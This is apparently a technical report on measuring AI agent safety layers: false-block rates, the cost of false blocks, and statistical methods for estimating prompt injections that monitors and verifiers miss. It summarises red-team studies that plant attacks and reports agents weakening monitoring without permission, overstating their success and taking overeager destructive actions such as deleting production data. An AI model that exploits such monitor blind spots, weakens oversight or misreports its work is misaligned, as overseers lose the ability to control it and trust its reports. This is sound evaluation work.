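The reviewer approved about 99% of the actions it judged, while 99.93% of all actions went ahead. The second figure shows how rarely a denial disturbs the agent's work. If a person had been approving the judged actions by hand, there would have been 720 interruptions instead of 3. This 240-fold reduction is in line with OpenAI's statement that Auto-review sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often.

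Sandbox settings can change the denial rate among reviewed actions even if the reviewer stays the same. OpenAI advises users to add narrow rules allowing routine commands that keep going to review. Suppose such rules removed 360 routine actions from review, all of which the reviewer would have approved. The reviewer would still deny 7 of the remaining 360, so its denial rate would rise from 1% to 1.9%. The user would face the same 7 denials, and the rate over all actions would stay at 0.07%.

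Some of the seven denials may have been correct, so none of these percentages is a false-block rate. OpenAI came closer by measuring how often the reviewer approved requests that users had approved. On requests from internal Codex work in March 2026, the rate was 99.1%. If every one of those requests was harmless, the reviewer's false-block rate on them was 0.9%.

However, users approve some harmful requests, so a few of those denials may have been right. The set is also biased in the other direction because it leaves out harmless requests that users refused out of caution, which a reviewer is probably more likely to deny than the average request.

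### Refusal rates of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published production figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard chats against jailbreaks but don't judge tool calls. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training, in this case mostly to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The figures are useful here because they come from real traffic and are easy to misread.

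*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a shadow deployment of the next version on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries.

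The 87% drop that Anthropic reports in its summary of the work compares figures in different units. The first counts extra refusals per conversation and the second counts flags per query, and one conversation can contain many queries. Cunningham and colleagues also report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own build of the older design, and the new version reduces refusals by about a third from that rate. They set the thresholds of this build themselves, so it may not behave exactly like the version behind the 0.38%.

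Two intermediate designs refused a smaller share of queries than the new version (0.036% and 0.038%), but both cost far more to run, and testers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

Anthropic's summary also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries". In the paper, it is the share of all queries that the system flagged. Some of those were presumably real attempts to get weapons information, so the figure is not exactly a false-block rate. If 1 query in 5,000 were harmful and the classifiers caught nearly all of these, about two-fifths of the flags would be correct and the false-block rate would be about 0.03%. Without labels on the flagged queries, 0.05% is only a probable upper limit on the false-block rate.

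### From calls to tasks

A user cares less about the rate per call than about whether a task runs without trouble. Let *f* be the false-block rate per checked call, and suppose a harmless task contains *n* such calls. Each call gets through with probability 1 − *f*. If false blocks are independent of one another, all *n* calls get through with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so

share of tasks with at least one false block = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

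At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% per call, at least one false block would occur in 4% of tasks with 10 checked calls, 33% of tasks with 100, and 98% of tasks with 1,000. To keep 95% of the 100-call tasks free of false blocks, the rate per call would have to be about 0.05%, an eighth of the current rate.

Only checked calls count toward *n*, which leaves out file reads and project edits. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May 2026 include a denial. At 0.4% per call, the formula would give 10% for sessions with about 26 checked calls. The comparison is loose because some of the denials must have been correct and Gusto's rate per call is unknown.

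The formula's weak point is its assumption of independence. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides data for checking it. Liu ran prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and counted both the outputs flagged and the tasks with at least one flag. AgentDojo has 339 outputs in 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task, and τ-bench has 1,533 outputs in 675 tasks, about 2.3 per task. Putting these averages into the formula gives the predictions in the next table.

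| Detector | Benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks affected, predicted | Tasks affected, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | τ-bench | 11.0% | 23% | 20.9% |

The formula works well for ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo and badly for Prompt Guard 1, which flags the most outputs of the three detectors but affects the fewest tasks. Part of the error comes from using an average task length. For the same total number of outputs, a mixture of short and long tasks has fewer affected tasks than a set of tasks of equal length, because a long task often gets several flags but counts as affected only once. But all three detectors ran on the same AgentDojo tasks, so uneven lengths can't explain why they differ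 so much.

The remaining explanation is that false blocks cluster within tasks. A task often calls the same tool several times and gets outputs in the same format, so a detector that wrongly flags one output will tend to flag the others. The counts are consistent with this. ProtectAI v2's 102 flags fell in 67 tasks, about 1.5 per affected task, while Prompt Guard 1's 108 flags fell in only 52 tasks, about 2.1 per affected task. The observed shares are rough because they come from 97 tasks (Liu's 95% interval for PIGuard runs from 51% to 70%), but the gap for Prompt Guard 1 is too wide to be explained by chance.

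Davidovich and colleagues found that denials clustered much more under their security rules. Two-thirds of the runs under the strictest policy had no denials, while five tasks accounted for half of all denials.

When false blocks cluster, the formula overestimates how many tasks are affected, and the affected tasks have more false blocks than the average rate implies. With a false-block rate of 0.4% and 100 calls per task, the share of affected tasks could range from 0.4%, if the layer blocks every call in each affected task, to 40%, if no task has more than one false block. The formula, which assumes independence, gives 33%. A team with its own logs can count the affected tasks directly instead.

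### What a false block costs

The mildest outcome of a false block is a single retry, which Anthropic describes as the usual result. In worse cases, the agent takes a longer route, stops to ask someone, or never finishes the task.

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal deployment, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In the snapshot, it did so after four of seven. These figures include both false and correct denials, which call for different behavior. The user wants the agent to reach the same result some other way after a false block, but if the block was correct, that result may be what the layer was supposed to prevent.

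Smaller models recover much less often. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based verifier in front of five open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, in simulated customer-service work. When the verifier's message stated only that the call had not run, the agents recovered 5.5% of the denied actions. When it also included the broken rule and a hint, they recovered 9.1%. Most of these denials were for real violations, such as changing an order without the customer's confirmation, so the result concerns recovery from denials in general. Four of the five models completed more tasks when given reasons, and giving them adds almost no overhead.

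An agent that recovers from a block may still spend a lot doing so. In Davidovich and colleagues' study, successful runs under the strictest policy used 26% more tokens and 14% more tool calls than successful runs of the same agent on the same task without the policy. On one task, building a compiler, the agent succeeded 84% of the time with or without the restrictions, but the restrictions almost tripled the median cost. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding blocked software from its source code.

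On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the policy, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the agents rarely gave up. Runs that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%, while early stops hardly changed. A team that looks for false blocks only in sessions that end right after a denial will therefore miss most of the damage. These agents saw only system errors, with no explanation of the policy. A verifier that gives its reasons may lead to fewer aimless attempts.

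*The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured a design in which a verifier sends blocked actions back for revision. Agents with the verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without it. These increases include planning and checking as well as blocks, so they overstate the extra calls and tokens caused by false blocks alone.

When a safety layer limits repeated denials, false blocks can interrupt or end a task. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one exact action for a single retry, which the reviewer still checks and may deny again. Claude Code normally goes back to manual approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running unattended, with nobody to ask, Anthropic says it ends the process instead.

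If false blocks were independent, a rate of 0.4% would produce three in a row about once in 16 million sets of three calls. But an agent that keeps rephrasing one wrongly blocked command can get three in a row from that command alone. The limit of twenty counts denials over the whole session, so at 0.4%, false blocks alone reach it after about 5,000 checked calls on average, however well the agent recovers from each one. Long jobs don't run into Codex's limit of ten denials in 50 reviews in this way, because a steady denial rate of 1% would almost never reach it.

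## Estimating the injections that nobody noticed

A false block leaves a denial in the log and often an annoyed user, but a missed injection leaves neither. When an injection gets past the input screen, the log shows the verdict "allow", just as it does for a harmless email. If the agent ignores the planted text, or obeys it without visible damage, nobody has a reason to look again. In the worked example, nothing in the log distinguishes the 17 missed calls from the rest of the 99,517 allowed calls.

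A team therefore has to estimate how many injections its safety layer missed. It can audit a random sample of allowed traffic, audit suspicious allowed traffic more heavily, plant its own attacks, or compare two detectors. Each method relies on assumptions that can be wrong, and some of these errors make the layer look much better than it is.

### Verification bias

The easiest estimate uses the items that people have already reviewed, and it greatly overstates the catch rate (100% minus the miss rate). Suppose a team reviews all 483 blocks in the worked example and confirms that 83 of the calls were harmful. The layer stopped every harmful call the team knows about, so its catch rate appears to be 100%. If a user then reports one miss, the apparent rate drops to 83 out of 84, or 98.8%, which is still far above the true rate of 83%.

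Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

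But those 40 patients stand for 400. If 5 in 40 have cancer, there are about 50 cancers among all the patients with normal scans. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers among 100 patients. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117, which is 57%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983, and it carries over directly to a safety layer:

catch rate = *C* ÷ (*C* + *e* × *A*)

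Here *C* is the number of correct blocks, *A* is the number of allowed items, and *e* is the share of allowed items that are harmful. The team can get *C* by reviewing blocks and *A* from the log, so only *e* is hard to estimate.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the sick are no more likely than the healthy to have a biopsy. The assumption fails if doctors order biopsies because patients have worrying symptoms, or if auditors choose allowed sessions to review because they look odd. The auditors will then find more missed injections than they would in a random sample, and the formula will apply that inflated rate to all allowed traffic.

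Even with random selection, the estimate can depend on one or two cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected catch rate to 77%, and finding only one would raise it to 87%. They also describe a published study of a test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases, though one missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%.

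### Random audits of allowed traffic

Lawyers have long dealt with this problem. In a large lawsuit, each side searches its own files for relevant documents and hands them over, and the other side wants to know what the search missed. Lawyers call the discarded documents the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is the elusion, *e* in the formula.

The court opinion in eDiscovery Law's *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021) describes two proposals for checking the null set, the documents that the search terms did not return. The defendants offered to discuss further search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set. The defendants' offer has the same weakness as waiting for users to report missed injections, because people rarely have reason to suspect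 something they have never seen.

To estimate how many harmful items a safety layer missed, an audit team draws a random sample of the items it allowed, has people label them, and multiplies the harmful share by the total number of allowed items. This method is the most trustworthy because it assumes only that the sample is random and the labels are correct. It is also by far the most expensive when misses are rare.

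Elusion can be low even when the catch rate is poor. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe a case with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. Reviewers sample 1,500 documents from the discarded pile and find 10 relevant ones, an elusion of 0.67%. Because the pile is so large, this implies about 3,290 missed documents and a catch rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%.

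Misses by a safety layer are usually much rarer than that, so a modest audit will most likely find none. If reviewers read 500 random allowed calls from the worked example and find no misses, the true elusion could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or about 594 misses among all the allowed calls. With 83 correct blocks, the catch rate could then be as low as 12%.

| Allowed calls read, no miss found | Misses still possible | Catch rate could be as low as |
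|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 594 | 12% |
| 2,399 | about 124 | 40% |
| 5,000 | about 60 | 58% |
| 17,500 | about 17 | 83% |

The sample size of 2,399 is a custom from legal review. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces it to the sample needed to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. In the worked example, 2 percentage points of the allowed traffic is nearly 2,000 calls, but the whole log contains only 100 harmful ones. A team that used this sample size would therefore learn almost nothing about its misses.

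To rule out more than 17 misses, reviewers would have to check about 17,500 calls, over a sixth of the log, and find no missed injections. Correcting for the finite size of the log lowers this to about 15,300. A layer that had missed 17 calls would probably fail the audit, because a sample of 17,500 would contain about three of them on average, and reviewers would find none only about one time in twenty. A layer would need far fewer than 17 misses to have a good chance of passing.

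All this assumes that reviewers recognize a miss when they see one. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors judged whether records of research projects contained sabotage. They flagged 30 of the 55 sabotaged projects and 17 of the 49 honest ones. If reviewers of a safety layer also recognized only 55% of misses, they could find none in a sample of 500 calls even if there were up to about 1,090 misses overall, and the catch rate could be as low as 7%. At the auditors' false-alarm rate, reviewers would wrongly flag about 6,000 calls in a sample of 17,500 harmless ones, so every finding would have to be rechecked before it was used in the formula. A single tool call should be easier to judge than a whole research project, but reviewers will probably still make both kinds of error.

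Reviewers may also judge an item less strictly if they know that the layer allowed it. The protocol in a 2018 antitrust case about broiler chickens addressed this by mixing documents from different groups. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, an expert received 500 documents that a reviewer had marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had left unread, without being told which were which. The equivalent for a safety layer is to mix some blocked calls in with the allowed ones. Ahmadia and colleagues add a second pass in which reviewers see the original decision and may change their own, provided they log every change.

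The timing of an audit can also bias its result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) analyzes the common legal-review practice of recalculating the estimated catch rate after each batch of documents and stopping as soon as it reaches the target. The estimate varies by chance, so it is likely to be too high when it first reaches the target. In the paper's simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of 10 relevant documents, the true catch rate at the stopping point averages about 45%. A safety team makes a similar mistake if it audits a small batch every week and publishes the result of the first batch in which it finds no missed injections.

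### Sampling suspicious items more heavily

Most of the reading in a random audit goes to calls that are obviously harmless. If some other signal suggests where the misses are, reviewers can read more calls there, as long as the calculation corrects for it. Write π for the chance that the audit would select a particular call. Then

estimated misses = sum of 1 ÷ π over all the misses found

If reviewers read one call in three from a group, each miss they find there counts as three, as with unevenly sampled blocks. The method assumes that the team knows every sampling probability π and that none is zero, because weighting cannot account for misses in a group that reviewers never sample.

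Suppose a second model scores the 99,517 allowed calls and finds 1,500 of them suspicious, and that 12 of the 17 misses are among those 1,500. The team reads 500 of the suspicious calls, or one in three, and 500 of the remaining 98,017, or one in 196. The reviewers will typically find about four misses among the suspicious calls and none among the rest, which gives an estimate of 12 misses and a catch rate of 87%. But about one time in 40, they will also find one of the other five misses. That miss counts as 196, so the estimate rises to 208 and the catch rate falls to 29%.

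Over many audits, the estimates average 17, the correct number of misses, but a single audit almost never gives a number close to that. The typical error (the standard error) is about 32 misses, only a little better than the 41 of a plain random audit of the same size. If the suspicious group had contained all 17 misses, the typical error would have been about 6. The improvement over a random audit depends almost entirely on the few misses that the second model also rates as harmless.

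The layer's own score is a poor guide to where its misses are, because a call that the layer misjudged with high confidence will be in the group that reviewers hardly read.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested weighted sampling on 1.7 million online comments. They used a ten-keyword filter as a stand-in for a moderation system. It had an accuracy of nearly 95% but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. To estimate this catch rate, they grouped the comments that had passed the filter by a classifier's score, read a small pilot sample from each group, and then read more comments from the groups where the pilot results varied most. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor classifier made the method less efficient but couldn't bias the result, because humans supplied the final labels.

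Toxic comments made up 4.1% of what the filter let through, so even a small sample contained many of them. Wei and colleagues wanted to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value, which takes about 2,200 labels with random sampling. The same formula gives about 560,000 labels for the 17 misses in the worked example, more than five times the number of allowed calls. Even half that many labels would be more than the number of allowed calls.

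Gains can be larger when errors are rare and the score is informative. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines groups with weighted sampling inside each group. On a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong 1% of the time, this method's estimate from 100 labels was about as precise as one from 900 random labels. On a breast cancer dataset, though, weighting by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the score was a poor guide to the errors. Adding the groups more than made up for the loss there, but it made the estimate worse on two other datasets, and a team can't know in advance whether either technique will help.

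### Planting attacks

A team that plants attacks knows exactly how many harmful items there are. It might send its own agent an email with hidden instructions to forward a file to an address the team controls. Or it might insert an attack into the record of a real session and run the layer on the result, which is safer and easy to repeat for each new version. The live email test, however, also shows whether the email reached the input screen at all.

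A miss rate measured on planted attacks applies to real attacks only if the two sets are similarly hard to catch and contain a similar mix of kinds. The team usually has no way to check either condition.

Apollo Research's two-week pilot on auto mode, described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), mostly followed the second approach. Apollo inserted harmful steps of varying severity into real coding sessions. It also ran tests on existing benchmarks and used attacks that changed during a session. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic then strengthened the verifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

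Anthropic reports that on this held-out set, the verifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This result is more convincing than the fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% across both sets, which includes shared attacks that Anthropic could have fixed one by one. If the old miss rate on the held-out set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%. The newly missed attacks would offset nearly a third of the improvement because the 2% applies to a much larger group.

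Apollo designed its attacks to find the verifier's weak points, and Anthropic describes these attacks as more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. The 7% figure should therefore overestimate the miss rate on real traffic. But real harm can be harder to recognize than a planted attack. Auto mode missed 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic data-theft attempts and 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The real miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than one measured on synthetic attacks.

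Apollo also raises the question of what should count as a miss. A verifier could step in when an agent makes a risky change to code, or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. If the test requires a block at the first point, a verifier that waits counts as having missed the attack, even though it may still prevent all the harm.

OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Trębacz and colleagues report the following catch rates.

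| Synthetic test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions: unintended data transfer, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections: remote code execution, theft of secrets, uploads to outside services | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections, all categories, including deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version, counting a rejection of any action in the run | 96.1% |

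The two miss rates for injections, 0.7% and 9.8%, differ only in which attacks they include. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of the additional cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. If so, some of the supposed misses were mislabeled, and the reviewer was right to allow them.

The mix of attacks would matter just as much in real traffic. Suppose Auto-review had the same miss rates there as on the overeager actions and the three categories of injection. It would miss 8.8% of harmful actions if nine in ten were overeager, but only 1.6% if nine in ten came from injections. Nobody knows the actual mix, so a separate miss rate for each kind of attack is more useful than the average.

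Tests of a whole agent need care because the agent may resist the attack by itself. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even with the permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The verifier had almost nothing left to catch, so the perfect score is very weak evidence of how many harmful calls it would miss.

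### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch shows what share of the population they caught the first time. Applied to injections, this method, called capture–recapture, doesn't require anyone to read ordinary allowed traffic.

Suppose two detectors check the same traffic, and reviewers confirm that the first found 60 injections, the second found 50, and 40 of these were the same. The second detector found 40 of the 60 injections known from the first, so it seems to catch two-thirds of injections. If its 50 are two-thirds of the total, there are 75 in all:

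estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Together, the detectors found 70 of an estimated 75 injections, so about 5 were missed by both. If the first detector is the safety layer, its catch rate is 60 out of 75, or 80%.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted formula that works better with small numbers. It adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it also gives about 75, with a 95% interval of roughly 69 to 81. The study lists four conditions: both sources must cover the same population, a case that appears in both must be recognizable as the same one, the sources must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source.

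Both detectors have to check the same items, including the ones the safety layer blocks. If an input screen removes the injections it catches and an action verifier checks only what remains, the two will have hardly any catches in common, and the estimated total will be far too high. Reviewers also have to remove false alarms from both detectors' lists before making the estimate, since a false alarm on only one list inflates it.

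Independence usually fails in the other direction. Suppose there are 100 injections, 25 of them in a language that neither detector can handle. Of the other 75, one detector finds 60 and the other finds 50, with 40 found by both, and the formula again gives 75. It would also give 75 if there were 1,000 injections in that language, because injections that neither detector can catch don't affect any of the three counts.

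A milder version of this problem arises whenever some injections are easier to catch than others. Both detectors find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. The extra overlap makes each detector look better than it is, and the estimated total is too low.

Data from Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, show how far off the estimate can be. Song had AI models look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. In one pair of reviews, a Claude model found 56 errors and a GPT model found 64, with 35 in common. Independent reviews would have had about 24 in common. The formula gives a total of about 102 errors, with about 17 missed by both models, but 65 were actually missed by both. For two reviews by the same Claude model, which together found 64 errors, the formula gives a total below 80.

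Using models from different developers helped, but the estimate was still a third too low. Some pairs of detectors have misses that are closer to independent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared pairs of monitors on 344 requests. The best pair missed 163, and would have missed 149 if their misses had been unrelated, a difference within the margin of error. The next pair missed 190, against a prediction of 192. However, these were the best two of 21 pairs, and pairs with little overlap in their misses tend to rank near the top.

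The researchers could check for independence only because they knew about all 344 requests. On live traffic, a team can't check for it with only two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources because testing whether two are independent takes a third. A third detector can't help with injections that all three miss. A team with planted attacks can also run both detectors on them and measure how far the overlap exceeds chance. Without evidence of independence, it is safer to treat the capture–recapture total as a minimum.

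### Incident reports and flagged sessions

An incident report proves that the layer missed a particular injection, which none of the statistical methods can do. Reports can't give a miss rate, because people report only the harm they notice. They will notice a deleted database within hours but may never notice a copied password. The number of reports also rises when users become more watchful, even if the layer has not changed.

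Reports are more useful as a source of new tests. In *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, Mola, Guo and Potts describe how the monitoring company Datadog does this for the safety layer on its own agents. Its test set combines simulated attacks with real traffic. Datadog also runs further checks on production traffic, and when they find an anomaly, engineers add the record to the test set. Over time, this makes the planted attacks more realistic, but only for kinds of attack that at least one of the checks can detect.

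Some companies also have a pipeline that flags suspicious sessions for later review. Anthropic used one to compare auto mode with manual approval. It took flagged sessions from May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

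These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags as well as on how much harm occurs. Suppose there were a million manual sessions and a million auto mode sessions, with serious harm in 63 of each, and the pipeline flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rate would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if a denial by the verifier made the pipeline more likely to flag a session, because the sample would then include many auto mode sessions that were flagged because the verifier had prevented something.

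Anthropic does not say what triggers a flag, so the bias could also be in the opposite direction. Users choose their own mode, and those who keep manual approval may be working on more sensitive systems. Auto mode sessions may be longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested, but that doesn't address any of these problems. Grading a random sample of all sessions in each mode would remove the pipeline's influence, and assigning the modes at random would also remove the effect of users choosing their own.

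*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions, some of them from the SWE-chat collection, for two kinds of misbehavior. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent had seriously weakened some form of review or monitoring without permission, and in 1.8% it had seriously overstated its success. The judge read every session, so no earlier filter could distort these shares. A second model then rechecked only the sessions that the judge had marked as severe, and could overturn the verdict. This recheck removes false alarms but doesn't recover cases the judge missed, so the only evidence of those misses is a comparison with a small hand-labeled set.

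## Deciding whether a verdict was correct

In the worked example, the number of harmful calls was given as 100 out of 100,000. On real traffic, a team has to determine which calls were harmful. It can base these labels on the user's decision to approve or refuse an action, a policy written in advance, the outcome, an expert review, or a second model. All of these sources produce some wrong labels. Because harmful actions and false blocks are both rare, even a small share of wrong labels can exceed the rate the team wants to measure.

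### The user's approval

The user's decision is the easiest label to collect, since any agent that asks for permission can record the answer. But users approve almost every request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

Anthropic suspects that many of these users click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of prompts if 1 in 1,000 were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of permission prompts. That fits Anthropic's suspicion, but plans also contain much more to disagree with.

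Anthropic's experiment, which planted one dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers, is better evidence. Anthropic recruited them through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The command replaced only the text of a permission prompt partway through the session, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
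|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rejection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two tester rates come from different people. Some of the drop could be because people who clicked through quickly reached 50 prompts more often than people who read carefully.

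The testers' own systems weren't at risk, which may have made them less careful than working developers, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The comparison included no harmless commands, so it doesn't measure false blocks.

Even with these limits, the table shows how treating user decisions as the truth would distort both precision and the miss rate. The 800 commands that auto mode blocked and testers approved would all count as false blocks, so measured precision would be 15% even though every block was correct. The measured miss rate would be too low, at 4%, because auto mode allowed 6 of the 143 commands that testers rejected. The true miss rate was 11%, or 116 of 1,053 commands.

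The miss rate looks too low because testers tended to miss the same commands that auto mode missed. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Anthropic's 17% miss rate may also be too low, because people found the 52 overeager actions it is based on.

Careful users may still lack the information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and filesystems, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Users who review code carefully may also approve actions with less care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully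 reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Even a sincere approval can be the wrong label. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved, and many of them may have been glad of it. Yan therefore separates whether the task required an action from whether the user wanted it. Approval is evidence that the user wanted the action, but it doesn't show that a verifier should have allowed it without asking.

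### Written policies and outcomes

A policy written in advance gives every reviewer the same rules, but it can't include the limits a user sets later in a request. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in penetration testing, where a client pays someone to try to break into its systems and says which ones are off limits. Eight models judged 4,897 tool calls by AI agents. With only a general policy and the proposed call, the median model caught 0.5% of the violations. When the models also saw the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94%.

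Users can write the policy themselves, but they may put off deciding what to allow. In another group in Yan's experiment, participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision until a prompt appeared. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in these prompts.

Outcomes are more objective evidence, but a run without a harmful outcome may still include a violation. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) set 30 security tasks in which an agent could obtain a secret code only by breaking the limits in its instructions. Submitting the correct code therefore proved a violation, and agents did so in 227 of 1,440 runs. A model judge then read the other runs and flagged 331 more as violations. In 46 of these, the code appeared in a tool output but the agent never submitted it,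 so a check of the final result would have passed them.

In live traffic, too, an undamaged database doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority, because a dangerous command may have failed.

### Expert labels and ambiguous requests

Experts can take the request into account, but they don't always agree. For *ScopeJudge*, five professional penetration testers labeled every tool call. They saw the general policy, the request and the session up to that call, but nothing afterwards, so the call's outcome couldn't influence them. By majority vote, 7.7% of the calls were violations.

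All five experts agreed on 88.1% of the calls. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each flagged 7.7% of calls at random would agree about 86% of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

The five experts had a kappa of 0.64, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. At this violation rate, that means a typical pair agreed on about 95% of calls. But at least one expert disagreed on 11.9% of calls, which is more than the number of violations, so a miss rate measured against these labels depends heavily on how the vote settled the disputed calls.

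Many disputes over verdicts are about what the user authorized. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. Anthropic wants its verifier to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another reviewer could reasonably call that a false block.

A team can have two people label each item independently, without seeing the layer's verdict, and measure their agreement with kappa before they discuss the labels. A third person can correct obvious mistakes. If the request supports both readings, the item belongs in a separate "unclear" class. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends using disagreements to find out whether the label, the guidelines or the automatic judge was wrong. If the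 guidelines change, the team has to recheck the old labels.

The team should then report each rate twice, counting the unclear items first as harmful and then as harmless. For example, auto mode missed nine of the 52 overeager actions in the set, a published miss rate of 17% that counts all 52 as harmful. Suppose five of the nine were unclear and the other 47 actions were plainly harmful or correctly blocked. Counting the five as harmless would lower the miss rate to four out of 47, or 9%.

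Dropping unclear items without saying so will usually make a checker look better, because its errors tend to be among those items. In *ScopeBench*, the model judge's verdict matched the experts' on 67 of the 68 runs where all five experts agreed, but on only 24 of the other 32. A set of deliberately vague requests will contain far more unclear items than ordinary traffic.

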